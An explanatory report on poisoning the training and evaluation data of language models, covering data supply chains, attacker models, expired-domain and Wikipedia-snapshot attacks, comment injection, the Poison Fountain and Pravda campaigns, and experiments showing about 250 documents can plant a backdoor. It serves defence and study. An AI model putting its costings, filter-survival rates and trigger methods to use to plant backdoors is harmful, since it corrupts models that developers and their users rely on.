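# Defending AI training and evaluation data when an attacker can corrupt only some of the sources

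## How data reaches a model and what a partial attacker can change

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train or evaluate a machine-learning model, in order to change the model or the results of its evaluation. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed that outsiders could spoil a spam filter by sending it messages, and in 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it, picked up offensive statements from them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes both cases and cites a survey in which companies feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

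Language models give attackers more openings because their developers gather text, labels and test questions from many suppliers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its disclosure template for AI models mentions public datasets, private datasets, scraped web data, user data and synthetic data. An attacker can seldom reach all of this data. Someone who edits a website, bribes a labeller or runs a few hundred fake accounts controls only a small part of it. In security terms, a source is a supplier that an attacker can compromise as a unit, such as a website, a labelling firm or a pool of voters. The damage one compromised source can do depends on where its data enters the model and what the attacker can do to that data.

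### From web crawl to release

Few developers disclose enough for an outsider to trace their data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria. Of the 27 that released trained weights but little of the material used to produce them, none broke down its pretraining text by domain well enough to earn credit. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted training-data statements under a California law, AB 2013, though the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary. Olmo 3, a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data in late 2025, is a good example to study because it is one of only three releases in the audit that met the domain criterion.

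Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists six sources of pretraining data, totaling 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 3.87 billion documents. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), supplied 76.1% of the tokens. Academic PDFs that the institute's crawler fetched made up 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.9%, web pages about mathematics 2.6%, papers from the preprint server arXiv 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

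Several parties control whether text on a web page reaches the training set. The site's owner decides whether strangers may post, the crawler's operator decides what to save, and the developer decides what to keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who can only post text has little or no direct control over any of these decisions. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and dropped 84.6% of them for faults such as spam phrases, heavy repetition or a language other than English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, of which 3.15 billion entered the final mix, or about one in 80 of the original documents.

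The developers scored the surviving pages for quality and repeated the best of them up to seven times, so one page could count as much as seven. The scorer is a model whose training examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and a chatbot. In principle, someone who corrupted WildChat could therefore change which web pages were included without altering any of them.

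Who can alter a source also depends on timing. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, so editing Wikipedia today cannot change it, but whoever hosts the stored copy still can. The arXiv papers came through the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it along the way.

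The developers followed pretraining with a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. More than half of these tokens were synthetic, meaning that software, usually another language model, had produced them. One portion contains 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model wrote from Reddit posts. The suppliers of that portion include the people who wrote the posts and the maker of the model.

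Post-training is the later stages of training, which use smaller, selected datasets. It usually begins with fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. The smaller version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons step by step, was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million prompts with answers. About 188,000 of the prompts (8%) came from WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya, datasets with contributions from outside users and volunteers. Other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations typically collect fine-tuning data through crowdsourcing or open-source communities, and that this data is difficult to vet.

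The next kind of data is preference labels, which are judgements that one answer is better than another. Many developers pay people to make them. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues instead built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker relative, Qwen3 0.6B. No one compared the answers, so no labeller could be dishonest, but every label depends on Alibaba, the outside company that makes both models. If the larger model's answers had a fault, training would treat it as the behaviour to prefer.

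The last training stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a checker scores the attempt. Roughly 105,000 prompts came with a reference answer, a set of test cases, a rule to check or, for open-ended chat, another language model as judge. An attacker who can edit a reference answer can change what the model is rewarded for.

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish outsiders who place data on the web and wait for a crawler from people who can send samples directly to the collector, such as users of a chatbot or spam filter. When a company trains on its customers' ratings, every account holder can slightly influence the labels, including anyone who opens many accounts.

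Evaluation inputs are the test questions, answer keys, votes and graders people use to judge a model. Olmo 3's developers relied largely on public test sets, which other research groups wrote and host. They trained many small trial models on different mixtures of data, ran the tests on each one, and used the scores to set the proportions of the actual training mixture. A corrupted test could therefore have changed the training data as well as the published results.

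### What the attacker wants the model to do

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, explain the main kinds of attack with a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and parrots. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker makes the model worse in general, for example by swapping the labels on some of the training photographs so that the classifier confuses dogs and parrots. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs or topics. The classifier might mistake one particular dog for a parrot but label nearly every other photograph correctly.

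A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other feature. In the example, the trigger is a yellow sticker. The attacker adds the sticker to a small share of the training photographs and labels those photographs "parrot", after which the classifier tends to call any dog with a yellow sticker a parrot. Unlike the other attacks, a backdoor also requires someone to include the trigger in an input to the finished model.

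Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found the same words used for different things. "Stealthy" can mean that the poisoned text is hard to spot, or only that there is little of it. They use "targeted" for an attack that forces a particular wrong label, whereas Cinà and colleagues use it for an attack on particular inputs, which is the sense that matters for a model with millions of users.

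An ordinary accuracy test can reveal untargeted poisoning but will usually miss targeted attacks and backdoors. Suppose the developer tests the classifier on 10,000 new photographs and expects 95% correct. If swapped labels have lowered accuracy to 85%, the test shows a thousand extra mistakes. A targeted attack on a single dog adds at most one mistake, and none if that dog is not in the test, while chance alone moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points, or 20 photographs. The backdoored classifier makes no extra mistakes unless the test includes dogs with yellow stickers.

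Developers can miss even untargeted poisoning. They often split one collection into a training part and a test part, so the swapped labels end up in both, and some of the model's test score can come from reproducing them. A sound comparison needs a trusted set, a small body of data whose origin and content the developer has checked. Some attacks also leave accuracy unchanged and damage something else. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to respond.

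### How much the attacker controls

Different measures of an attack's size can give opposite impressions of the same danger. A poison rate is the share of all training data that is poisoned. A poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples or documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The table compares 250 items with two collections with round-number sizes and the datasets behind Olmo 3 Think, and gives the number of items an attacker would need for a poison rate of 0.1%.

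| Collection | Size | 250 items as a share | Items needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million documents | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 1,000 |
| One billion documents | 1,000,000,000 | 0.000025% | 1,000,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix | 3.87 billion documents | 0.0000065% | 3.87 million |
| Fine-tuning examples (smaller model) | 2,268,468 | 0.011% | about 2,270 |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | 0.125% | 200 |
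| Reinforcement-learning prompts | 104,869 | 0.24% | about 105 |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, the attacker must poison a thousand times as many documents when the corpus is a thousand times larger, but a larger corpus gives no protection against an attack that needs a fixed number of documents. Readers also need to know the corpus size to judge whether a defence that withstands a given percentage of poison is enough. A method that withstands a poison rate of 0.01% covers 100 documents out of a million and 100,000 out of a billion, so it would cover an attack that uses 250 documents only in the larger corpus.

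A source's share of the data also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. Academic PDFs are 2.2% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix but 13.6% of its tokens, because papers are long. Web comments are short, so a campaign of comments makes up a larger share of documents than of tokens. Graf and colleagues report the rates in their training experiments as shares of tokens, ranging from 0.001% to 0.1%.

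Counting whole sources suits an attacker who takes over a supplier and can then change everything it delivers. But one corrupted source out of Olmo 3's six could mean Wikipedia and Wikibooks, with 0.04% of the tokens, or Common Crawl, with 76.1%. Whether Common Crawl counts as one source also depends on the attacker. Someone who breaks into its archive could change any of it, while a website owner can change only their own site, one of a vast number in the crawl. It therefore makes sense to treat all the data that a single break-in could corrupt as one source.

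### Who picks the sources, and what they can do there

Two attackers who control the same number of sources can differ in strength. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of attacker. In both cases, a learner receives N datasets of equal size, of which k are untouched, and the attacker's power is the corrupted share, α = (N − k)/N. A fixed-set attacker can corrupt only the sources that are already compromised, whatever they contain. A flexible-set attacker sees all the data first and then chooses which N − k sources to corrupt.

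Suppose ten firms supply preference labels and the attacker can corrupt two, so that α is 0.2. The fixed-set attacker can corrupt only the third and seventh firms, whose passwords it has stolen. The flexible-set attacker reads all ten files, notices that the second and ninth firms supply nearly all the labels on medical questions, and corrupts those two. A defence against the fixed-set attacker has to handle one unknown pair, while a defence against the flexible-set attacker has to handle whichever of the 45 possible pairs does the most harm given the data that arrived. The flexible-set attacker's choice does harm even before any false labels are added, because discarding the honest labels from two well-chosen firms skews the remaining data. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that learning can succeed against either attacker if fewer than half the sources are corrupt and each source supplies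 enough data.

Real attackers often fall between the fixed-set and flexible-set cases. A gang that has broken into a few labelling firms is close to the fixed-set case, while an insider at the company that merges all the files is close to the flexible-set case. Someone planting text on the web can choose the sites but has to do so before the crawl, without seeing the rest of the collection. A developer who does not know which attacker to expect is safer assuming a flexible-set one, though this may mean planning for an opponent who does not exist.

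The attacker's abilities within a source also matter. Someone who posts comments can only insert text, while a site's owner can also rewrite or delete it. A labelling firm may be unable to change the answers it compares but can reverse the verdicts, which researchers call label flipping. In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead alters the examples slightly while every label still looks right to a human checker. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all the literature deals with inserted or substituted text, so deletion has had little study. Yet a supplier who leaves out every document on a subject also changes what the model learns, without leaving a bad document for anyone to find.

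Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target and how it is trained. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including the training data and the algorithm. A black-box attacker does not, so it commonly trains a substitute model on similar data and prepares the attack on that, hoping that it also works on the target. The attacker that Graf and colleagues study has no access to the developer's code, data or weights and does not know which pages the crawler will visit, but can run filtering tools that other developers have published. Konstantinov and colleagues instead assume an attacker that knows every dataset, the distribution behind the data and the learning algorithm. A defence that holds against that attacker also holds against weaker ones, but an attack that works only with that much knowledge may never happen. An experiment is therefore hard to interpret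 without knowing how much the attacker was assumed to know.

### Measuring attacks and filters

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues score each output 1 for success or 0 for failure, then average the scores over the test inputs. If the attacker wants dogs with yellow stickers classified as parrots, and the model does this for 150 of 200 such dogs, the rate is 75%. Scores can also fall between 0 and 1, which suits language models, where an answer may be slightly or grossly insulting. The rate means little without a baseline. If a clean model already mistakes four of the same 200 dogs for parrots, then 2 of the 75 percentage points are not due to the attack.

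Evaluating a filter for poisoned data takes two measures. Recall is the share of poisoned items it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. In a million documents of which 250 are poisoned, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 225 poisoned documents and wrongly flags about 10,000 clean ones, so roughly one flagged document in 45 is poisoned. If the same 250 were among a billion documents, the filter would still catch 225 but would wrongly flag about ten million clean ones.

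## Web pages that outsiders can buy, edit or comment on

Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the attacker's data is already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how it could get there and identifies two weaknesses in the timing of data collection. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change before a developer downloads it. Others contain copies of sites that anyone can edit, and an attacker can predict when those copies will be made.

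### Domains that change hands

Image datasets are often too large to distribute as files, and copyright or privacy law can also prevent it. Publishers instead release a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and developers download the images themselves. LAION-5B is one such list, with five billion entries. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls an address can change the picture there. Website owners only rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and gain control of every address under it.

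In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. The table gives their results for five of the datasets. The last column is each dataset's size multiplied by the share for sale, and the figures in the last two columns are minimums.

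| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 buys | Images that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

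Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, so a buyer can get a larger share of each one, but the same money buys far more images in the large recent datasets. Even a new dataset can have expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already expired on the day it was released.

A purchased domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains, including at least one from each domain. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this method. The only match was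 a domain speculator whose site returned an advertisement in place of every image.

The researchers then tested the effect on a model trained on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, they replaced 1,000 images in the copy, or 0.00025% of the dataset, but kept the captions, since a domain's new owner cannot change them. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target pictures. In a second test, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

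A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, can prevent this kind of substitution. The publisher releases a hash with each address, and the download tool discards any image that no longer matches. This offers no protection if the image was already malicious when the publisher computed the hash. It also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals, so a hash check would have discarded 62% of the available images, almost all of them presumably harmless. Looser hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a malicious image that still matches.

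After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the publishers of six of the ten datasets added hashes. LAION-400M's makers kept the check optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the warning, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Publishing hashes is also not enough if download tools ignore them. Two older collections of face photographs had hashes, but only one of six popular download scripts for each collection checked them. The researchers added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

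The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Text collections are less exposed, because an archive such as Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys a domain today can change what the next crawl collects, but not the copies already in the archive.

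### Snapshots at predictable times

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on the copies of the whole encyclopedia that it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but about a third of malicious edits last longer than an hour. If a malicious edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so they could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour.

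From these figures they estimated that an attacker who tried once on every article could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because copying them takes less time and the timing varies less. The researchers used only edit histories and did not alter any articles. They expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

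Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen, from more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, to a tiny fraction of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. But the number of documents is still large. Graf and colleagues found that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data, or about 2.6 million. If an attacker altered one in a thousand of these, that would be 2,600 documents, about ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

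Copying the articles in random order over a full day would make it much harder for an attacker to time an edit to the snapshot. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to find and undo vandalism, so a malicious edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time unless the attacker kept restoring it. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day before release and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Both measures work less well on rarely visited articles and in languages with few editors. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

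These defences depend on a trusted original or on editors who undo bad changes. Most of the pages in Common Crawl have neither.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who owns no websites but leaves comments on other people's. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that such a comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities: that a page takes comments, that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

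To estimate the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. Working on their own copies of the pages rather than the real sites, they replaced existing comments with questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words, then ran the text-extraction and filtering tools used for Olmo 3. The table applies the resulting rates to a million crawled pages.

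| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three rows make up the filtering stage, which 5.5% of pages survive. The overall probability that a page reaches the training set is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

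The attacker would need to post far fewer comments than that, because nearly all of the 190,000 attempts fail on pages that don't take comments, and a program can skip those pages. Counting only pages that take comments, the attacker needs 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. Many of those would require an account, however. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without one. An attacker who used only such pages would still post about 6,300 comments but would have to search roughly 820,000 pages to find enough of them, if pages that need no account survive the filters as often as the rest.

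An attacker could need many more comments than Graf and colleagues estimated. They simulated the injections, so no spam filter or moderator could remove them. They also started from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, so their estimate assumes that the crawler returns after the comment appears. They sampled a single crawl, in which removing duplicate documents made no difference. Olmo 3's developers combined many crawls, and removing duplicates eliminated about three quarters of the documents they still had at that point. If they kept an older copy of a page, they would lose any new comment on it. Other companies' crawlers and filters may also let through more or less than the one public set of tools in this study.

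Rewording poisoned comments does little to get them past the filters. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly.

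Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes. But to poison that many, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, which would take about 68 million comments for a release of about two billion pages. The estimate of 6,300 comments is more relevant to a real attack, since a few people with automated accounts could post that many.

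Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, although advertising networks can put an outsider's advertisement on many sites at once without the site owners' approval. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that fill them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of those showed the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. A few slots did add text to the page, but all of it was Google's suggested topics or stray computer code rather than text written by advertisers.

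Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can also remove an attacker's text. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3% of the pages. In a test of backdoors meant to produce harmful answers, the harmful text survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. Strings of random characters almost never survived. Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors that depend on an odd trigger than against false claims in ordinary language. If a developer rewrote every page and the attacker needed 250 documents with the trigger intact, the number of comments required would rise from 6,300 to about 94,000.

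Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers prepare data, but have not tested any of them. The first is to separate comments from the rest of the page, then delete them or filter them on their own. This addresses the main weakness, which is that a filter can let a bad comment through because the article is good. Deleting all comments would also remove useful discussion, so filtering them separately seems better. The second is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The third is to compare successive crawls of the same page and flag new comments. This would constantly flag active forums, so a flag would be a reason to check the text, not to discard it.

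Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating comments. Of the pages with comments, 85% used WordPress, a program for running websites, so making its default settings stricter would reach most of them. Developers cannot rely on this, because website owners have little reason to protect someone else's training data. The risk is greater for developers working in languages with less text online, because the same number of comments makes up a larger share of what they collect.

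### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, an untargeted poisoning campaign that began around the start of 2026, relies on website owners who support it. They forward requests from AI crawlers to the campaign's server, which replies with newly generated text or code containing errors. According to Futurism, the campaign's organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. The organisers are anonymous, but one told The Register that members work for major US AI companies.

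The best evidence on what it has achieved comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 of the server's responses in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322. The checkers found at least one defect in about 68% of the sample, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or faulty logic.

Some of this material has reached Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues searched the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 and confirmed 14 pages by reading the stored copies. All 14 came from the campaign's own server. The one supporter's site they could identify was not in the archive. Since they could only check addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, 14 is a minimum, but it is tiny beside the roughly two billion pages in each crawl. It is also well below the threshold of 250 for planting a backdoor, though we can infer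 little from that threshold about how much faulty text would make a model worse in general.

Common filters would not reliably remove the material. Zhang and colleagues ran the code through StarCoder2's filters, a public set of tools for preparing code, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About 65% of the code that passed was defective, almost the same share as before filtering, so the tools were checking the code's form and missing its errors. StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, though, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one. Three public sets of tools for filtering text let through 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the material written as ordinary text, and none removed text because it was false.

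Nobody has yet found Poison Fountain's output in a released training set. Zhang and colleagues searched a version of FineWeb, a large public training dataset made from Common Crawl, but that version could not contain any because it ends in June 2025, before the campaign began. They did find a page from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, so content from a hostile website had passed through the crawler and the filters into the dataset. It was the only such page they found among 443 million documents, although Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from the maze in the two crawls they searched.

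Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so its effect is unknown. The poison would be hard to remove afterwards because the server writes a new response to every request, so a developer cannot recognise it by comparing it with known copies. Blocking the campaign's own address would have caught the 14 known pages but would miss any that supporters serve from their own sites. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where people announce such sites, and checking whether code works and factual claims are true.

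### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It appears to aim for targeted poisoning, mostly on Ukraine and Russian foreign policy. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on a multilingual language model, puts the network at more than 190 websites and 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. Few people seem to read the sites, one of which had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the sites were aimed at AI systems and named the tactic "LLM grooming", as its researchers explain in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

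The best-known evidence that this works comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In early 2025 it tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers (Meduza, 2025). This does not prove that training data was poisoned, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article its model never trained on. NewsGuard itself described the target as the data that chatbots retrieve. Many people nevertheless took the result as proof of poisoned training data, and *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, stated that the articles had become part of the training data of major chatbots.

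Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the case of a technology journalist who published a false article on a personal website, calling its author the best hot-dog eater in the profession. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were repeating the claim. Companies do not train and release new models that fast, so the chatbots must have found the page through search rather than training, even though the post's title refers to training data.

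Links in a chatbot's answer are another sign that it used live search. Working with the Finnish company CheckFirst, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found chatbots citing Pravda websites as sources (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Whether a false claim came from search or training matters because a company can block a website from its chatbot's search at any time, but blocking the site does not remove a claim the model learned in training. DFRLab regards full retraining as the only remedy for that.

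A model with no access to the web would give better evidence about training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab first searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found only 37 articles up to November 2024 but about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that can run without web search, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model could continue it word for word.

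This test could not settle the question for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. So DFRLab tried older propaganda. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times that year. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.

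The RT result is good evidence that the article's text was in the training data, though the model may have seen it on other sites that copied it. The failure with Reliable Russian News does not show that its text was absent, because models usually recite only text they have seen many times, and they can learn a claim from an article without being able to repeat its wording. DFRLab takes the failure as a sign that pages in Common Crawl do not always reach a model, which is true in general, but this test cannot establish it.

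DFRLab also checked Glassbridge, a group of websites that spread Chinese state media. Common Crawl had visited many of them but saved pages with no article text, because the articles appear only after a browser runs a script. The same limitation kept advertisements out of the archive. It protects developers by accident, and a crawler that runs scripts would collect the articles.

DFRLab's evidence does not establish its conclusion that Pravda's presence in Common Crawl will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. On average, one in 80 Common Crawl documents survived filtering for Olmo 3. At that rate, about 500 of the 40,000 articles would remain. Well-formed news articles might survive more often than average, but removing duplicates could eliminate many of them because the network mostly republishes other people's text. Nobody has measured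 how many such articles it takes to change a model's answers about Ukraine. The number probably depends on how much other text on the same subject is in the training data, so the risk is greatest for obscure claims and for languages with little training data.

Developers can remove known propaganda sites before pretraining. TildeOpen's developers now drop the Pravda network's domains, along with other sites under EU sanctions. They also filter Russian-language web pages by subject because, they argue, Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics and leaves the web with a one-sided record. Blocking domains takes little effort and loses little of value, but it misses sites that nobody has identified and text that has spread to other sites. DFRLab and CheckFirst found the Pravda network's links and claims on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts,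 so a developer who blocks every Pravda domain could still collect the same claims from those sources.

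## How many poisoned documents are enough, and whether later training removes them

An attacker must get enough text into a pretraining corpus to change the model, and the change must survive the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot or an agent. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed a certain percentage of the corpus, which made large models look hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time.

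### The 250-document result

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted as a model learns. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the larger models got far more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

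The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each word is hard to predict from the ones before it. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200, while the attack failed with 100. Using 500 made the backdoor appear earlier in training but did not make the final gibberish much worse. In graphs published with the study by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind it, the larger models ended at a rise of roughly 350 to 500 with either 250 or 500 documents.

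The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on this percentage, the 13-billion-parameter model should have been about 20 times harder to poison.

In most of these runs, larger models were trained on larger corpora, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. The extra clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn from fewer examples. In runs that changed only the corpus size, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents whether its corpus was the usual size, half that or double it. Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison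 rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training examples, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the poisoned behavior. This would rarely hold back an outsider, whose documents would be scattered across many batches.

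Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta chatbot, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results, where S is the attack success rate, b the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker therefore needs about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is safer to use within the tested range than beyond it.

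However, the number needed varies. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. (The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the parameters.) *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on a single task, reports an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models with only 10 poisoned examples, or 1% of the fine-tuning set. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the original models on three standard capability tests.

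### Does only the count matter?

Graf and colleagues provide a separate check, because they planted a preference that needs no trigger. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and counted how often the answer favouring the attacker's company was more probable. They report the amount of poisoned text as a rate. Each corpus held about 40 tokens per model parameter, so the rates can be converted into approximate counts, which the table gives for two of the models before fine-tuning.

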